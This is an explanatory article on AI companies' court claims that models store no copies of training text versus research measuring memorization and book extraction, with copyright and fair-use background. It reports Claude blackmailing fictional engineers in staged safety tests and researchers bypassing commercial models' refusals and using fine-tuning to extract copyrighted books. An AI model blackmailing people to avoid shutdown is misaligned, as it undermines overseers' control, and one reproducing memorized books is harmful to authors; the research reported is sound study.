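# AI Companies in Court and in Safety Reports: Conflicting Accounts of What Models Take from Training Data

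## Two accounts of the same model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe their models to two audiences. One is courts and regulators, who want to know whether a company broke the law when it built or sold a model. The other is safety researchers, customers and governments, who want to know how and why a model can fail. Both descriptions have to address what a model takes from its training text, and they are not always consistent.

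In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", according to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic explained why its model Claude had blackmailed fictional engineers in staged tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail largely to Claude reverting to what it had learned from its earliest training text, and suggests that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

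OpenAI made the first statement and Anthropic the second, so they don't show one company contradicting itself. They show a tension across the industry, where lawyers play down what training text leaves behind in a model while safety researchers look for it. OpenAI's letter takes a litigation position, which is what a company asserts in court filings, or to a regulator on a legal question, to avoid or limit liability. Anthropic's post is a safety disclosure, a published account of a model's risks, its failures or their causes.

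### How training works

A modern language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, where the structure is ax + b and the adjustable numbers are 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input.

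Pretraining is the first and largest stage of setting a model's weights. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The Copyright Office uses a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* as an example. After "There are few", Jane Austen's next word is "people", so the training procedure adjusts the weights to make "people" slightly more probable there, then does the same for each remaining word in the passage. Another book has the sentence "There are few sights sadder than a ruined book", so training on it adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights reflect the grammar, facts and styles that many texts share, but the procedure does not prevent them from also reflecting one particular text very closely.

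After pretraining, a model will continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation and turns down some requests. The line between the two stages is blurry, and outside firms sometimes resume pretraining on a model that someone else released. The later training cannot cover every situation, and where it gives no guidance, a model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to this tendency.

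Ordinary users never interact with the weights directly. They use a product that surrounds the model with filters and other software, so a passage the weights can produce may never reach a user.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers often mean different things when they say a model has "memorized" text. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines the term for legal readers: a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A plot summary does not count, and neither does a stock phrase found on many web pages.

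Under this definition, memorization is a property of the model's weights and is fixed once training ends. Extraction is deliberately getting the model to output memorized text, usually to measure how much it has memorized. Regurgitation is the output of memorized text during use, whether or not the user wanted it. A researcher who types in the first paragraph of a newspaper article to see whether the model produces the rest is attempting extraction. If a student asks for background on the same subject and the model responds with the article's own paragraphs, that is regurgitation. Cooper and Grimmelmann insist that regurgitation is a symptom of memorization that has already happened, and that the user's prompt does not create the regurgitated text.

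AI companies often reply that weights hold only statistical patterns. That is correct, but a pattern can be as general as English word order or as specific as one sentence. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 that used Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent. It assigned each remaining word a probability above 90 percent, given the words before it. No general rule of English makes "ideas" likely to follow "Colorless green", so the pattern in the weights is, for practical purposes, the sentence. Five words are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but longer passages can get into the weights in the same way.

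Google told the Copyright Office in 2023 that no copy of the training data is "present in the model itself". The companies' own engineers routinely measure memorization. Google's technical report on the Gemma 3 model, as the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) points out, defines "exact memorization" as token-for-token reproduction and "approximate memorization" as a match within a 10 percent edit distance, which roughly means that at most a tenth of the passage differs. Whether Google's two accounts conflict depends on what "copy" means.

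### What copyright law asks

In the United States, anyone who copies protected expression without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The exception that matters most to AI companies is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide it case by case by weighing four statutory factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains roughly as follows:

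1. The purpose and character of the use. Non-commercial uses do better here, and so do transformative ones, which put the work to a new purpose or give it a different character, and which nobody would take as a replacement for it.
2. The nature of the work. Copying from a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying from a news item or a technical article.
3. The amount taken. Less is safer, though courts have sometimes allowed the copying of entire works and have sometimes refused a short excerpt because it was the "heart" of the work.
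4. The effect on the market. Courts look at sales the copying displaces now, and at the harm that would follow if the practice became widespread.

Fair use law sets no number of words that is always safe to copy. What a model retains can matter to several fair use factors, because a product that outputs long stretches of a book makes more of the book available to the public and is also more likely to replace a sale.

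Copyright protects expression but not ideas. A novelist owns her sentences and, to some extent, her developed characters, but not the idea of a computer that refuses to be switched off.

### What each audience rewards

Lawyers write court filings to win, so they have no reason to go beyond the question in dispute. In disputes over stored copies, that question is whether a model counts as a "copy" under the Copyright Act, which depends on whether a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from it. A company can answer no without fully describing what its model's weights contain.

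American procedure also lets a party argue in the alternative. Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*) lets a party state as many separate claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". An AI company may therefore plead that its model contains no copies, that any copies it does contain are fair use, and that if they are not, the user who prompted the model to produce them is to blame. The Eleventh Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, reversed a judge who had refused to let a plaintiff plead this way. Quoting a standard treatise, the court noted that inconsistency in pleadings "does not necessarily mean dishonesty", since a party may be honestly unsure of the facts.

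That latitude is a reason not to criticize every mismatch between a brief and a research paper. It applies less to the 2023 letters, because the companies were answering a public inquiry and described the technology without qualification, not as an argument in the alternative. They also had their own interests at stake. Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023) noted that lawsuits were already accumulating when they wrote.

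Safety disclosures are supposed to give other people information they can act on. The most formal kind is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model's cybersecurity skills and assessed its alignment at length. It also said it would not make the model generally available and promised to use the findings in deciding how to release later models. On its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI promises to share test performance, the risks it measures and the steps it takes. A good disclosure names causes, states how sure its authors are and mentions the explanations they discarded. Kutasov and colleagues do this, though a defence lawyer would probably have preferred them not to speculate about causes at all. They set out three possible causes of the blackmail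 and argue for one, hedging it with "largely" and "we hypothesize".

Safety reports contain some salesmanship too. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version for general readers, announces near the top that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. These are reasons to discount safety reports somewhat, as one would a legal brief.

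Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the first papers on memorization, complains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025) that lawyers on both sides of copyright cases misuse them. One filing emphasized that his team found only 109 near-duplicates of training images among 175 million generated ones. But the team had started from 350,000 training images and generated 500 pictures for each, so the 109 should be measured against 350,000. Even then, the count is a lower bound, because the researchers wanted to prove that private data could leak and did not try to estimate how often a model reproduces art. Opposing lawyers have cited the same paper as evidence of copying.

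### Three ways two statements can relate

Setting a litigation position beside a safety disclosure is only informative if one is clear about how they differ. There are three possibilities.

- Contradiction: both statements cannot be true. Example: "this model cannot reproduce any of its training images", next to a test in which the same model reproduces one.
- Difference of scope: both statements are true, but of different things. Example: the coding assistant Copilot rarely outputs memorized code in ordinary use, while larger models memorize more when researchers prompt them with passages from the training data.
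- Difference of emphasis: both statements are true, but one of them misleads when it stands alone. Example: in OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) the company calls its models "learning machines, not databases", and a paragraph later concedes that on rare occasions they repeat expressive content.

Differences of scope are the easiest to mistake for lies, and most of the confusion comes from the word "copy". In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue that memorization in the engineer's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Their example is an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It contains exactly as much information as the readable file, but arguably it is not a copy, because nobody can get the work out. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue instead that a model that has memorized a text is a copy of it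 in the statute's sense. An extraction experiment can therefore refute a "no copies" claim under one definition of "copy" and have no bearing on it under another. The fair test is what the company would have led its reader to believe.

By that standard, the OpenAI letter and the Anthropic post differ in scope. A model trained on hundreds of stories can retain none of them and still absorb the expectation that a threatened AI fights back, and copyright would not protect that expectation anyway. If anything, Anthropic's explanation fits the companies' claim that models learn general lessons from what they process. It is harder to reconcile with a company blaming users for what a model does, because it traces the behaviour to the training text and to gaps in the developer's own safety training.

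### The three legal positions

Three litigation positions matter most here. The first is that models contain no stored copies. OpenAI still made this claim in July 2026 on its help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The claim matters because, according to The Atlantic, plaintiffs could ask for a model's destruction if a court decides that the model is itself an infringing copy.

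The second position is that training is a transformative use, which favours fair use even though it copies whole works. The largest test is a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models "learn" from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

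The third is limited liability for harm, where the company argues that responsibility for a bad output lies wholly or partly with the person who prompted it. OpenAI argued this when the *New York Times* showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles, calling the newspaper's prompts "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the capacity to reproduce the articles was in the model before anyone typed a prompt. Companies have since made a similar argument in suits over injuries to users, which do not involve copyright.

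## How models retain text and how researchers measure it

Researchers can test whether a model can reproduce a particular book. So far, current methods have recovered little of most books from models but almost all of a few, which is awkward for both sides in court.

### Why training stores some passages nearly whole

A model improves during training mostly by learning patterns that many texts share, and no separate step saves text. Shared patterns don't help it predict an invented name or a surprising word, so it can improve on those only by encoding something about the particular passage. A passage that appears once in the corpus usually has a faint effect, and adjustments for other texts overwrite much of it. If the passage appears hundreds of times, the adjustments accumulate until the model gives a high probability to each of its tokens in turn.

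Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated often in their training data, such as famous quotations. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested models whose weights anyone can download. The seven largest, from four companies, had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear widely online.

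Larger models can also memorize more, because their extra weights leave more room for details that help predict only one text. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The 8-billion-weight version, also trained on that book, memorized far less. But models of similar size can differ just as widely. The same test recovered 49.1 percent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8 percent from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9 percent from DeepSeek V1 67B. Alibaba and DeepSeek may have removed duplicates more thoroughly, or never trained on the whole book. Cooper and colleagues say researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others.

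Some retention may be unavoidable. Haviv and colleagues point to theoretical results showing that, for certain learning tasks, a model cannot do well without keeping information about its training examples. Those results do not establish whether the retained information is an author's protected wording or a bare fact.

### The arithmetic of extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a text in the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Researchers have usually run it once per passage, with the software always choosing the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed how a single run can miss a memorized passage. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token ranked second, so the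 software chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original. When the software instead drew at random from the most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance p of producing a 50-token passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it:

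p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success in n tries is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.95, then p is 0.95^50, or about 0.077, and nine tries give a slightly better than even chance of producing the whole sequence at least once. At 0.80 per token, p falls to about 0.000014, and an even chance takes roughly 49,000 tries.

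| Probability per token | Chance of the 50-token passage (p) | Tries for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.52% | 135 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 700 |
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | about 49,000 |

Because the fall is so steep, even a p of 0.1 percent is strong evidence of memorization. Ordinary prose almost never gets 50 such high probabilities in a row. Researchers can find p by running the complete passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each actual token, so they don't need thousands of tries. This requires access to the probabilities, which open-weight models allow and commercial products typically don't.

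The formula for the number of tries assumes that every try uses the same prompt and the same random sampling. Beam search, which instead follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the best, can sometimes produce a passage with a p of about 0.1 percent on the first attempt. One person is unlikely to make 49,000 tries, but the users of a popular product together could. If a million users each sent the right prompt once, the passage in the 0.80 example would come out about 14 times.

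Exact matching also undercounts retained text, since a copy with one changed comma fails the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 percent chance of producing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Counting two slightly different versions as well raised the total to 35.8 percent. For Wikipedia text, allowing small differences raised the share of passages that could be extracted from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

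### Why fifty tokens, and what can still go wrong

Fifty tokens is about 37 English words. The exact number is a convention, but a minimum length reduces false positives, where the output matches a text that the model never memorized. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible sequences, so a long exact match is very unlikely to be chance. A five-word match may be a stock phrase, or it may come from the prompt, as when someone asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence.

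Researchers check for false positives with a negative control, running the same test on text the model cannot have memorized. In one of two such controls, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the models. One was the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, all of its roughly 62,000 passages had a p less than a trillionth of the researchers' 0.1 percent threshold.

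The researchers then tested Phi 4 on Coates's book. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The model produced text from only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. It had very probably learned these from other sources. So a long match is good evidence that a model memorized the words, but it does not always show which source they came from.

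### Two hundred books in open-weight models

In their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They drew 100 books at random and chose the other 100, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested each book in overlapping 100-token windows, each starting ten characters after the last, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book within at least one passage that the model would reproduce with a chosen minimum probability.

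Average extraction rates are misleading because memorization varies widely between books. Only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but the model had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3 percent at the 0.1 percent threshold. It had memorized very little of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The table uses stricter thresholds.

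| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books are closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter* in how much of their text the model retains. This weakens both the plaintiffs' claim that a model is a copy of everything in its training data and the defendants' claim that weights hold only general statistics.

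Coverage is measured on fragments, each prompted with the real text that comes just before it, so anyone extracting a book this way would already need the book. To test something closer to actual copying, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search and added the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced the entire book, about 300 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case and say most of the other books they tested are not like it.

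### Thirteen books in four commercial models

Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and add filters that block it, so results from bare weights may not carry over. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Starting from a short piece of each book's opening, they tried to get the model to carry on to the end, and they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Two of the four models refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The other two complied with a plain request. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

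| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Safeguards bypassed to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94 percent of *1984* and of two public-domain novels. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. As a control, the researchers used a novel published in July 2025, and none of the four models reproduced text beyond its opening.

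The table's figures don't support a ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the single best run. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. A refusal changes what a user gets but not the model's weights. Even the 4 percent comes to about 3,200 words, a long extract by most standards. All four models are from 2025, and the figures may not hold for later ones.

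### The dispute over fine-tuning

If safeguards only hide text that the weights still store, further training might uncover it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* with fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, using an author's books as examples. They then gave the models summaries of 81 other books and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt of 300 to 500 words.

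Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with unbroken passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books alone led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well in a test on one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, while machine-written stories worked much less well. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on text like that in the pretraining corpus restores a model's ability to reproduce other books it has memorized.

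In tests of Llama 3.1 405B at different stages of training, coverage reached 92 percent before Meta taught the model to follow instructions and was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent afterwards. Fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

The study's weak point is how it calculates coverage. After prospective plaintiffs began asking about citing the study, Cooper (2026) published a detailed critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper co-wrote the four other extraction studies described above, so this is partly a disagreement between researchers with rival ways of measuring the same thing.

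Cooper's first complaint is about length. Liu and colleagues count any run of five or more words that appears both in an output and anywhere in the book, and pool these matches across outputs totaling about 100 times the book's length. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they report coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was meant to expand.

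The prompts may also reveal the text that the model is supposed to recall. Each summary is about half as long as the excerpt, follows its order and often repeats its phrases. Liu and colleagues discard five-word runs that also appear in the prompt, but a capable model can rebuild a sentence from scattered words. In an example that Cooper made up, the summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. If the model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book contains those eight words, they count as memorized.

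Cooper faults the study for not testing books published after the models were trained, a control that would show how much of the score comes from luck and leakage. The closest it has to such a control is the experiment with machine-written stories. After training on those stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper objects that the paper calls this score close to zero but treats similar scores elsewhere as memorization.

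One version of the paper includes several checks that Cooper says are missing, so Cooper appears to have worked from a different version. The checks only partly support Liu and colleagues. One is a breakdown of the covered words by the length of the run they appear in. When models were tested on authors other than the one they had been trained on, 76.6 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and only 11.7 percent were in runs of 20 or more. Average coverage was 48.5 percent, so runs of 20 or more words cover only about 6 percent of a typical book.

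Another check scores each book against outputs written for an unrelated book, which gives an average of 11.1 percent from coincidence alone. That is far below the main results, but the check cannot detect leakage because the summaries used for those outputs describe a different book. The paper also reports almost no correlation between how closely a summary follows its excerpt and the length of the longest exact match the model produces. But this test uses only the longest match, and leakage would mostly produce short ones.

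So the 85 to 90 percent figure is not a good measure of how much of a book a model has memorized. Cooper does accept the long passages as genuine extraction, and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more. For GPT-4o, passages of more than 50 words cover 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and a summary that leaked some of the book's wording is a poor explanation for that much coverage.

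### Memorization and legal copying

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization and infringement do not always coincide, so even a perfect measurement of memorization would not settle whether a model infringes. A model can memorize a phone number, which copyright does not protect. It can also draw a recognizable Super Mario in a scene that appears in no training image, and the drawing may infringe because the law protects the character as well as each picture of him. Extraction tests miss cases like this. When Ahmed and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 with the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it continued with the book's characters and plot in new words. Their method scored this output as zero, though a court might find that it infringes.

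Haviv and colleagues also doubt that extraction proves there is a copy inside the model. A PDF reader can open any file without first being given part of its contents, whereas the researchers who extracted *The Great Gatsby* prompted the model with text from the book. Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to studies that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at. A scan carries information about the picture, but it does not prove that the brain contains a copy.

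This objection is fair for some experiments but weak against the best ones. A prompt containing the first few words of *Harry Potter* cannot supply the other 300 pages. The prompts that produced long passages of Coates's book from Llama produced only famous quotations from Phi 4, so the rest of the text must have come from Llama's weights.

Researchers can measure memorization and deny that models contain copies in the same paper. Hayes and colleagues, eight of the nine from Google or Google DeepMind, measure memorization throughout their paper, but write in a footnote that models "do not 'contain' bitwise or code-wise copies of their training data". That is accurate if a copy means a stored file, and it closely resembles what Google told the Copyright Office. The statement is misleading on its own, though, because they go on to say in the same footnote that a model which can be induced to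 generate very close copies of training examples has "memorized" them.

### What a measurement has to state

A claim that researchers extracted some percentage of a book is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The prompts. With 50-token prompts, coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B is about 12.5 percent. With 800-token prompts it is nearly 80 percent.
- The threshold, meaning both the shortest match that counts and the lowest probability. Raising the minimum probability from 1 to 50 percent cuts the *Harry Potter* figure for the same model by more than half.
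- The number of tries. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet started on *Harry Potter* and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. The more attempts it takes, the easier it is to argue that the user is responsible for the copy.
- The controls, which should use the same prompts and scoring on books the model cannot have seen.
- The cost. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs in the fine-tuning study cost about $11,500, a figure the study does not report. Scattered fragments at that price are unlikely to replace sales of a book, which matters for the fourth fair use factor.
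- The choice of works. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorized. Their results show that extraction is possible, but not how common it is.

For a copyright case, Haviv and colleagues would also ask whether the output resembles protected expression, whether the resemblance persists across varied prompts, and whether the model would have produced similar text without ever having access to the work.

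## The claim that models do not store copies

AI companies have made this claim in three main forms since 2023, each narrower and easier to defend than the one before. They first said that a model holds no copies of its training data. OpenAI then said that copied text comes out only through a rare bug, and by 2026 it was saying that this happens in about one ChatGPT conversation in a million.

### The letters to the Copyright Office

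In a 2023 letter, OpenAI denied that models store copies of the information they learn from. Google more broadly denied that the model contains any copy of the training data, "whether text, images, or other formats", according to The Atlantic. Meta also wrote that models do not store copyrighted data, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*.

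There is a good case for these statements. Nobody can open a file of weights and find a novel in it, because the file has no index and no place where the novel begins. Each weight helps to predict a huge number of texts. A model is also far too small to hold everything its developer trained it on. In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generator company Stability AI, said in a podcast that it had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could re-create any of them. His figures support the companies, though, because the file is one fifty-thousandth the size of the images, and no compression method could keep them all recognizable at that ratio.

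The size argument shows only that a model can't hold the whole corpus, but a model can still hold parts of it. A researcher who worked with The Atlantic got near-exact copies of several dozen training images from Stable Diffusion, the model Mostaque was describing, by prompting it with the images' captions from the web.

OpenAI and Google said without exception that models do not store copies. If "copy" includes text that someone can recover almost word for word, one heavily memorized book is enough to refute them. If a copy has to be a retrievable file, both statements are true and differ from the extraction research only in scope. But the companies were writing to a copyright agency, which would naturally take "copy" in the legal sense and wrongly conclude that no book could be recovered from a model. Of all the forms of the claim, the one made to the agency comes closest to an outright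 contradiction.

### "A rare bug"

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied in a blog post, which the newspaper's *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026) dates to 8 January 2024. OpenAI called such reproduction, or regurgitation, "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". In its February 2024 motion to dismiss the suit, OpenAI put regurgitation and hallucination (the invention of false statements) under the heading "Two Fringe Behaviors".

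Unlike the letter, the post concedes that models sometimes reproduce training text. It calls this "rare", and the evidence mostly supports that description of how often it happens in use. The post also calls it a "bug", but OpenAI's own lawyers have since given a different account of the cause.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the case brought by the Authors Guild and a group of novelists, attributes memorization to repetition, as the researchers do. OpenAI's lawyers write that a model learns that John Adams was the second president because thousands of training texts mention it, and that it may memorize an often-quoted passage from a novel for the same reason. They add that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted passage. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support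 of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an internal OpenAI presentation that described the training objective as making models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The quotation is only a few words chosen by an opponent, but it fits the OpenAI lawyers' account that memorization comes from the same process that teaches a model facts.

OpenAI treats regurgitation as a defect and has worked to reduce it, so calling it a "bug" isn't false. But the word is misleading because readers would expect a bug to have a fix, and none of the researchers The Atlantic interviewed thought memorization could be eliminated.

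OpenAI's 2026 brief also repeats the older claim, stating that the model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". Three pages later, OpenAI writes that researchers sometimes use the word memorization for the "encoding of specific text sequences". The two sentences are consistent only if encoding a passage is different from storing it. According to the brief, the plaintiffs' expert got one of OpenAI's models to produce 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI stresses that he used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them containing text from the plaintiffs' books, and that the excerpt is only 0.62 percent of the novel. But the excerpt is about six pages long, and a reader who has it would find it hard to see how encoding differs from storing.

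### Twenty-four in twenty million

The most precise form of the claim is a count in OpenAI's court filings. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI filed a brief opposing the news publishers' request for a ruling without trial. According to PayAuthors' summary, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles. OpenAI had already given that figure on 4 September in its own request for such a ruling against the publishers, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which has the same title as its brief against the authors.

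Dividing 24 by 20 million gives 0.0000012, which is 0.00012 percent, or 1.2 per million conversations. OpenAI also reports the rates that the plaintiffs' experts found, and its second brief gives similar figures for books:

| Whose search | Works searched for | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Articles of all the news plaintiffs | 1.2 |
| *New York Times* and Daily News experts | Their own articles | 1.1 |
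| Ziff Davis's expert | Its own articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting's expert | Its own articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept's expert | Its own articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 0.7 |
| Authors' side | The plaintiffs' books | 0.3 |

The rows are not all based on the same number of conversations. A rate of 0.02 per million would mean less than half a conversation in 20 million, so The Intercept's figure must come from a larger sample. The authors' side searched 108 million conversations and found 31 instances.

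OpenAI sets no minimum length for a match where it gives the figure of 24, and refers the court to a separate statement of facts. It says the longest verbatim passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words. The standard test in extraction research requires 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and the study of commercial models by Ahmed and colleagues ignored anything under 100 words. Under the 100-word minimum, there would be no matches in the news cases.

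OpenAI's expert found 14 instances of "verbatim or near-verbatim" text from the books. Twelve were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words. OpenAI adds that none exceeded 0.017 percent of a book. That figure seems inconsistent with the 122-word passage. For 122 words to be such a small share, the book would have to be at least roughly 700,000 words long, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.

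The count is higher under a looser definition that covers more than word-for-word copying. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an earlier estimate by the publishers' expert that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of outputs in the sample would contain relevant information. That would be 200 to 1,200 in 20 million conversations.

The rate also covers only the plaintiffs' works, so a conversation in which ChatGPT recited a page from another newspaper would not count. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that more than a billion people use its models each week. OpenAI can fairly call 1.2 per million rare, but if each of those people had one conversation a week, that rate would mean about 1,200 verbatim passages a week from these publishers' articles alone.

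In July 2026 The New York Times and the other news plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They allege that OpenAI allowed over a million of the selected conversations to be deleted and replaced them, then replaced another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the total at 10 percent of the sample, though those two figures add up to a little under 9 percent. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages.

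Those substitutions alone could not make a rare event common. If the about 1.7 million missing conversations had contained verbatim text at ten times the reported rate, they would have added about 20 instances to the 24. The complaint about live web pages matters for how often ChatGPT copies articles, but less for memorization, because text copied from a fetched page does not come from the weights. More seriously, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations after they sued, including ones that users had chosen to delete, and no one can now check what those conversations contained.

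### How both measurements can be right

A low rate in ordinary use is compatible with a model that has memorized a lot. For a memorized passage to reach a user, someone has to send a prompt that leads to it, the model has to produce it, and the safeguards have to miss it. Roughly:

rate in use = share of conversations with such a prompt × chance that the model recites × chance that the safeguards miss it

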